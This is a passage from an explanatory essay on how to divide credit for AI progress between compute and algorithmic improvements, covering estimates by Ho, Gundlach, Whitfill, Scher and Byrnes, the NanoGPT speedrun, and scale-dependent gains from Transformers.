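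The answer depends heavily on the target accuracy. By their formula, the compute needed to get 60 per cent of images right on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 80 per cent it halved every 6.7 months, and for 88 per cent about every three weeks. An early network might not reach 88 per cent with any realistic amount of compute, so nearly all the progress towards a demanding target counts as algorithmic.

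Erdil and Besiroglu therefore also took pairs of well-known models and divided the improvement in accuracy from one to the other among its causes. As in Patel and Han's experiment, the credit each change gets depends on which comes first. Suppose an old network gets 60 per cent of images right. A better design alone would raise this to 70, more compute alone to 65, and both together to 85. If the design comes first, it gets 10 points and compute gets 15. If compute comes first, it gets 5 points and the design gets 20. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is each change's average credit over all possible orders, which here is 15 points for the design and 10 for compute.

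| Older model | Newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a very large Vision Transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all their pairs, they attributed between 25 and 71 per cent of the progress to algorithms. Data's share is zero in the first row because both networks were trained on the same ImageNet images. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later.

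Averaging gives a single answer, but that answer depends partly on a convention. In the invented example, 10 of the 25 points appear only when the network has both the better design and the extra compute, and the Shapley value splits those points equally between the two. Averaging also requires a prediction for each combination that nobody built, such as a 2012 design with 2022 compute.

### Language models

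In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to 231 models, comparing how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, a standard collection. They started from DeepMind's formula for loss and let each parameter and token count for more every year, at a constant rate of growth. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

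Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, progress at about this rate is worth 22,000 times as much compute. (Later papers often date the same figure from 2012.) Ho and colleagues set it beside a million-fold rise in actual compute, which gives compute 58 per cent of the credit and algorithms 42. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the growth in compute at seven factors of ten instead of six. Since 22,000 is about 4.3 factors of ten, the shares become:

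compute: 7 ÷ (7 + 4.3) ≈ 62 per cent

algorithms: 4.3 ÷ (7 + 4.3) ≈ 38 per cent

These percentages look more precise than they are. Over nine years, a halving every 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190, and a halving every 4.5 months gives about 17 million. With a million-fold rise in compute, the algorithms' share could be anywhere from 27 to 55 per cent. The preferred estimate, a halving every 8.4 months, gives a gain of only about 7,400, and a gain of 22,000 would require a halving every 7.5 months. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain as large as 10,000 in their data.

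Their Shapley values attribute more of the progress to compute. Scaling up models and datasets accounts for 60 to 95 per cent, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, the algorithms' share is 19 per cent. Their share is probably lower partly because the famous models in these comparisons used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. "Algorithms" also includes better data here, because the formula does not separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text.

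### How the split changes

More recent estimates mostly give algorithms a larger share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and efficiency grows two- to sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites fourfold growth in compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency. Anson Ho, who led the language-model study, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 article published by Epoch AI. His best guess was a tenfold gain each year, including gains from training after pretraining, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The table pairs that guess with fivefold growth in compute.

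| Estimate | Growth in compute | Gain from better methods | Methods' share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest experiments, 2012–2018, with the ImageNet gain | 300,000× | 25× | 20% |
| Language models, 2014–2023 | 1,000,000× | 22,000× | 42% |
| The same gain, with more growth in compute | 10,000,000× | 22,000× | 38% |
| Safety report, lowest efficiency estimate | 5× a year | 2× a year | 30% |
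| Safety report, highest efficiency estimate | 5× a year | 6× a year | 53% |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 4× a year | 6× a year | 56% |
| Ho's best guess | 5× a year | 10× a year | 59% |

Some of the rise in this table's last column comes from differences in what the estimates measure, so the table does not show that algorithms overtook compute around 2024. The first row is based on an easy target in image recognition, the second and third on loss, and most of the newer estimates on ability test scores, which also reflect some training after pretraining.

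### Do all companies have equally good algorithms?

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula overstates the contribution of data and understates that of algorithms. If good algorithms let developers use less data, the error is in the opposite direction.

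Whitfill simulated a world in which algorithms improve by 45 per cent a year. When better algorithms tended to be used with more data, at a correlation of 0.5, the method's estimate was only 16.5 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 93 per cent when they tended to be used with less data, at a correlation of −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated companies differ.

For real models, he compared two estimates of how strongly loss responds to more data. Experiments that hold the method fixed give an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Ho and colleagues divide by this exponent to get their rate of progress, so that rate may be about nine times too high. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

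Whitfill's ninefold correction is hard to believe for the whole estimate. He worked it out only for data, and if it applied to everything, compute requirements would have halved about every six years, for a total gain since 2014 of roughly threefold. Yet Ho and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's alone cuts the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four, and the Transformer cut the compute needed for translation by a factor of 61. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. His objection shows that the estimate could be far off, but not by how much or in which direction.

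Experiments avoid most of this problem because the researcher, not the company, decides how much compute each method gets. That is a point in favour of Hernandez and Brown's older estimate, which put progress at a slower rate and came mostly from their own training runs.

### What counts as an algorithm?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and has no experience of training language models, argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that people use the phrase for five different things:

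- **The learning algorithm itself.** The Transformer was a huge improvement. Beyond it and Chinchilla's correction, Byrnes estimates a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.
- **Ways to handle longer texts.** These are probably very important, but he could not put a number on them.
- **Tuning for particular hardware.** This can save a lot, but it has a ceiling, since a chip cannot run faster than its peak speed.
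- **Better data.** This includes text that larger models write for smaller ones to learn from.
- **New kinds of training and use.** Reinforcement learning and the ability to handle images are examples, and efficiency is a poor way to describe what they add.

The third kind is easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 per cent of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 per cent until its engineers restore it. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as fast, and the company might well record this as algorithmic progress. But anyone who estimates compute from the number of chips, at a constant 60 per cent, has already included that improvement. Byrnes suspects that such double-counting helps explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put algorithmic progress at about fourfold a year.

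As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times the $73 it costs to train nanochat. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, the learning algorithm 5, tuning 2.5 and better data 8. On a logarithmic scale, the learning algorithm then accounts for only a quarter of the saving. Because he chose the factors to multiply to 600, the breakdown shows only that his account is possible.

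His ceiling for the learning algorithm may also be too low. Magic's 50-fold saving alone would exceed it, unless much of that saving came from data.

### Catching up with an existing model

The fastest estimates instead measure how quickly others can match an existing model's ability with less compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten tests. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line showed the required compute falling 16-fold per year, and an average using his own weights showed it falling close to 60-fold.

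Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. The later developer knows the goal is achievable, may know how the first developer reached it, and can train a model on the first model's outputs, as DistilBERT was trained on BERT's.

The method is also fragile. Scher's separate lines ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. Epoch AI illustrates how this happens with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year. More plausibly, the gap arose because xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did, as Whitfill's argument would suggest.

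Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, at first attributed the result to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. But he kept other objections, including that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on well-known tests. He agreed that threefold a year was too slow for catching up. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

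These results differ so much that the rate of progress remains very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli found that this rate was the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute. In his model, knowing the rate would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

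Ho's guess of tenfold a year is a reasonable middle position, but he doubts that new algorithms alone could explain it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate their methods should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Their designs are too similar for that to be plausible. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. He gets a lower estimate, two- to fivefold a year, from models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions with about the same training compute.

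### Does later training fit the measure?

Reinforcement learning can count as a compute-equivalent gain when an older model can do the same task and would only need more pretraining to do it equally well. Epoch AI estimates that this gain was about tenfold for early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions. It also cites gains of 5- to 30-fold for individual techniques applied after pretraining. These are rough calculations for particular tests and cannot simply be added to the yearly rates.

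One practical obstacle is that companies publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining, and the totals in Scher's dataset mostly leave it out. He thinks it was under a tenth of pretraining compute for the great majority of the models in it, but Grok 4 is an exception. As compute used after pretraining grows relative to pretraining compute, leaving it out will make new models look more efficient than they are.

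Another problem is that reasoning models use more compute for each answer. In one of Scher's examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. But the newer model cost more to use because it wrote far more text before reaching an answer. Training compute used to be a fair guide to what an ability cost, as Shah points out, but it no longer is when a developer can use less compute in training and more on each answer.

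Compute-equivalent gain fails as a measure when the older method could never have done the task. To express o3's lead over GPT-4o this way, we would need to know how large a model without reasoning training must be to match o3. If no practical size is enough, the gain has no meaningful value, as with an early image network that can never reach 88 per cent.

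## Can the contributions of compute and ideas be separated?

Counting factors of ten is a fair way to divide credit between compute and ideas only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in large training runs as in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They wanted to know which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published results, but their first experiments accounted for hardly any of it.

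### Taking a modern recipe apart

They began with ablations on a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model gives the right token a probability of about half a per cent.

| Newer component | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
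| AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights | 1.67× |
| A newer way to encode the order of the words | 1.44× |
| A newer non-linearity | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

These gains do not multiply together. Excluding AdamW, which they kept throughout, the table implies that a Transformer with all the older components should need 3.55 times as much compute. When they trained one, it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Removing one part from a system tuned around it therefore exaggerates that part's contribution.

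They also tested the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common design for language models before the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, although the gains measured separately had implied a factor of 21.7. Adding published estimates for three things they did not test (mixture-of-experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens) raised the total to about 76, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

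### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and fitted a power law to the avoidable loss, the part that more training compute (C) can remove:

avoidable loss = A × C^−α

| Design | Exponent α | Extra compute needed to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000× |
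| Transformer, 2017 style | 0.089 | 2,400× |
| Transformer, modern | 0.093 | 1,700× |

The Transformer's advantage is modest in small training runs and grows with compute. It seems to be an exception to the conclusion Baidu's researchers reached in 2017, that better designs lower the error curve without making it steeper. For language, they had compared two designs that both read text one token at a time. Later changes to the Transformer barely affected the scaling exponent.

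Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a training budget in 2023.

| Change | Gain at that scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88 per cent of the total. Both are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over the older method changes with the amount of compute. The second gain was calculated rather than measured in an experiment, by assuming that DeepMind's formula for loss was right and comparing what it predicts under each set of advice.

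These numbers come from very small models. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, less than half of what AlexNet needed, and the extrapolation is to a budget some 65,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent narrower than measured, the total falls to 485, and if it is 25 per cent wider, the total rises to 35,860. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, nobody did the same for LSTMs, and better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. To support the result, Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers.

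Their total also falls short of the 22,000 they set out to explain by a factor of 6.5. If ordinary improvements that help equally at every scale made up the whole shortfall, the share of the two big changes would drop from 88 to 72 per cent. I trust the direction of the finding much more than either percentage.

### Progress without a new idea

When a method's advantage grows with scale, a researcher can measure steady algorithmic progress in years when nobody improves an algorithm. Suppose avoidable loss falls with compute C as C^−a under an old method and as C^−b under a new one, where b = 1.2a, and the two do equally well at one unit of compute. The old method needs C^1.2 units to match the new one at a budget of C, so the measured gain is C^0.2, which grows with the budget.

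| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs to match it | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0× |
| 10 | 16 | 1.6× |
| 100 | 250 | 2.5× |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4.0× |
| 10,000 | 63,000 | 6.3× |

When the new method's compute grows 10,000-fold, the measured gain rises 6.3-fold, even though the method is the same in the first and last rows. If the old method's compute grows 10,000-fold instead, the gain rises 4.6-fold. If budgets rise tenfold a year, an analyst who compares each year's model with the old method will record algorithmic progress of 58 per cent a year, while one who compares it with the new method will record none.

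Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic case, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a stated baseline method. Byrnes makes the same point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he criticises the usual accounting for crediting a one-time switch with ever larger gains.

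The 352-fold gain needed both the Transformer and the compute. A company that had bought the same chips but kept its LSTMs would have got none of it. MIT FutureTech, the group's laboratory, therefore overstates the role of compute when it suggests, in a summary of the paper, that apparent algorithmic progress may really be driven by compute scaling.

### A race at a fixed size

One public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, rules out growth in compute as a source of progress. Contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a language model to a fixed loss on a fixed body of text as fast as they can. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's code for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement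 that bigger training runs cannot explain.

Much of the NanoGPT speedrun's apparent sixfold yearly improvement was catching up, as the first 20 records mostly applied techniques that researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 of the 31-fold total to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and only 1.6 to ideas that contestants invented. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at about three minutes in January 2025. The record time roughly halved between then and March 2026, an improvement of about 1.9-fold a year.

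In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach spreads the speedrun improvement over the whole period since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and gets a gain of 1.6-fold a year. His group's experiments imply almost the same rate for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The two estimates agree less well for 2019 to 2023 alone, when the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments imply only 2.9-fold. He suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on this benchmark and that his group missed some real innovations.

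At least one speedrun idea has proved useful elsewhere. Muon, a procedure for adjusting weights, came out of the third record, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, expects that some of the other tricks won't work at larger scales.

The speedrun also provides rare evidence of how much work new ideas take. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports an estimate of 16 hours of human work for each 1 per cent of speed-up, with most of the time going into ideas that failed. The total speed-up was by then 33-fold, which at that rate would have taken about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. The figure is very uncertain, and it leaves out the research behind the imported ideas.

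### What scale dependence implies

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, considers the implications if compute stops growing. It uses an earlier version of the MIT results, in which efficiency improved 21,400-fold for models at the growing frontier but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. It estimates that efficiency doubled every 7 months at the frontier and every 13 months at constant compute. Gundlach spreads the same 155-fold gain over a longer period, 2012 to 2023, which gives a doubling time of about 18 months. Most of the gain at constant compute came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

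The dependence on scale may be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They count mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale too, since it works only on models that are already fairly good, but nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute.

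Forethought agrees that the obvious reading of the evidence is that algorithmic progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing, but points out that the same evidence also allows for more discoveries at the next level of compute than in the past. If each level makes new ideas worthwhile, past discoveries are a poor guide to how many remain. Extra compute also makes a good idea easier to recognise. At the scale of 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that nobody could overlook it.

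If future innovations depend on scale as much as past ones did, a legal limit on the size of training runs would remain effective at slowing AI for longer than people have assumed, because efficiency at a fixed size improves more slowly than the headline rates suggest. It would also be harder to hold back research on algorithms while continuing to enlarge training runs, because the larger runs would lead researchers to the ideas the plan was meant to suppress.

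### Ideas need compute to be tested

Compute makes existing ideas more valuable, and researchers also need it to find out whether an idea works. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, that compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing became only about 1.3 times cheaper per year, so laboratories were spending more on experiments as well as on finished models.

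Even so, many of the ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments for the first Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no arithmetic, though some of those needed many chips. One of these, ZeRO, divides a large model among processors and was tested on a cluster with a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

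These estimates leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each idea built on, and the later, larger runs that showed it was worth adopting. The last omission probably explains why, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago reached the gloomier conclusion that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both findings can be true of the Transformer, which took little compute to invent but showed its full advantage only in much larger runs. On the other hand, researchers would have used compute more carefully if they had had less of it, so they needed less than they used.

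Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether a laboratory could make up for missing compute by hiring more people. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is above one if the two inputs can largely replace each other and close to zero if each is useless without the other.

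Their first model estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. This means that when researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, laboratories used about six times as much compute per researcher, as one would expect if the two were interchangeable. The second model assumed that research depends on the number of experiments run near the size of the largest AI models, and that these experiments become more expensive as the models grow. Its estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the second model is right, no number of extra researchers can make up for a shortage of these experiments.

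The data are too limited to show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and laboratories do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in the second model in advance, so they warn that the model's result could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists compute for experiments and compute for training the final model as separate bottlenecks, so a laboratory can run short of either.

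### Hardware and the choice of ideas

The computers people have also affect which ideas they pursue. Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware and software held neural networks back for decades. Many of the specialised machines of the 1980s suited programs that manipulate logical statements, as did LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn. Hooker thinks logic-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted these tools well.

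Since then neural networks have been the winners, and chip makers design processors around the matrix multiplication they need. Hooker's example of a possible loser is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to better track how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about Transformers, which could crowd out other kinds of language model that lack efficient hardware.

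The Transformer's success is partly due to hardware. During training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits a GPU, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order and leaves much of the chip idle. Gundlach and colleagues count FLOP, so their 352-fold gain does not include this advantage, and the gap in time and money was probably wider.

If Hooker is right, some apparent progress in algorithms is progress in finding algorithms that suit GPUs. It is impossible to say how much. She concedes that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and nobody has shown that capsule networks would have.

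### Good ideas attract money

Ideas also affect how much companies spend on compute. In early 2025, after DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, some commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argued the opposite. A better algorithm raises the performance a company can expect from its largest training run, which makes that run a better investment. It also makes AI services cheaper, and if businesses can use those services in place of other things they buy, such as labour, total spending on AI services rises.

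The essay's evidence is that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the increase. The essay also gives a counterexample from the wider computer industry, whose share of the economy shrank after 2000 although computers kept getting cheaper.

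According to scaling exponents measured at MIT, ten times the compute removes about 14 per cent of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19 per cent of a modern Transformer's. The switch to Transformers therefore made each further increase in compute more worthwhile, and it probably caused some of the growth in compute budgets after 2017 that the usual accounts credit to compute.

### Does a share of the credit mean anything?

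The effect of more compute depends on the ideas available for using it, and an advance in either can lead to an advance in the other. This makes it less reasonable to divide the credit for AI progress between them than to divide the growth of a rectangle's area between its width and height. If the width doubles and the height triples, the area grows sixfold, and on a logarithmic scale the width accounts for 39 per cent of the growth. That division is reasonable because doubling the width doubles the area whatever the height, and stretching one side does not stretch the other.

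In the worked example, the shares again depend on which change comes first. The switch of method gets 17 per cent of the credit if it comes after the extra compute, but none if it comes before, because the new method is no better than the old one without the extra compute. The Shapley value would average the two and give the switch 8 per cent.

Averaging cannot fix the other problem, because it takes the growth of compute and the arrival of ideas as given, when each partly caused the other. A split such as 62 per cent for compute and 38 for algorithms is useful as a record of how fast the two quantities changed, but it does not show how much progress there would have been if one of them had not changed.

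Narrower questions can be answered if they specify what changes, what stays the same and at what scale. With a tenth of the compute and the same recipe, a modern Transformer's avoidable loss would be about 24 per cent higher. If the extrapolation holds, an LSTM would have needed about 350 times the compute to match a 2023 Transformer. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would have meant a delay of three to four years, perhaps longer, because weaker models would have attracted less money. For small models of a fixed size, methods have recently improved roughly 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year, though some of the ideas came from others in the field whose budgets were growing.

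One can also ask what held back a particular idea at a particular time. At the speed assumed earlier for AlexNet, the fastest supercomputer of 1998 would have needed nearly four years for the original Transformer experiments, so a lack of compute ruled them out. In 2012, forty gaming cards of the model used to train AlexNet could have done the same arithmetic in just over three weeks if they had shared the work efficiently. A well-funded laboratory could have afforded the cards at any time in the next five years, but nobody had yet designed a Transformer.
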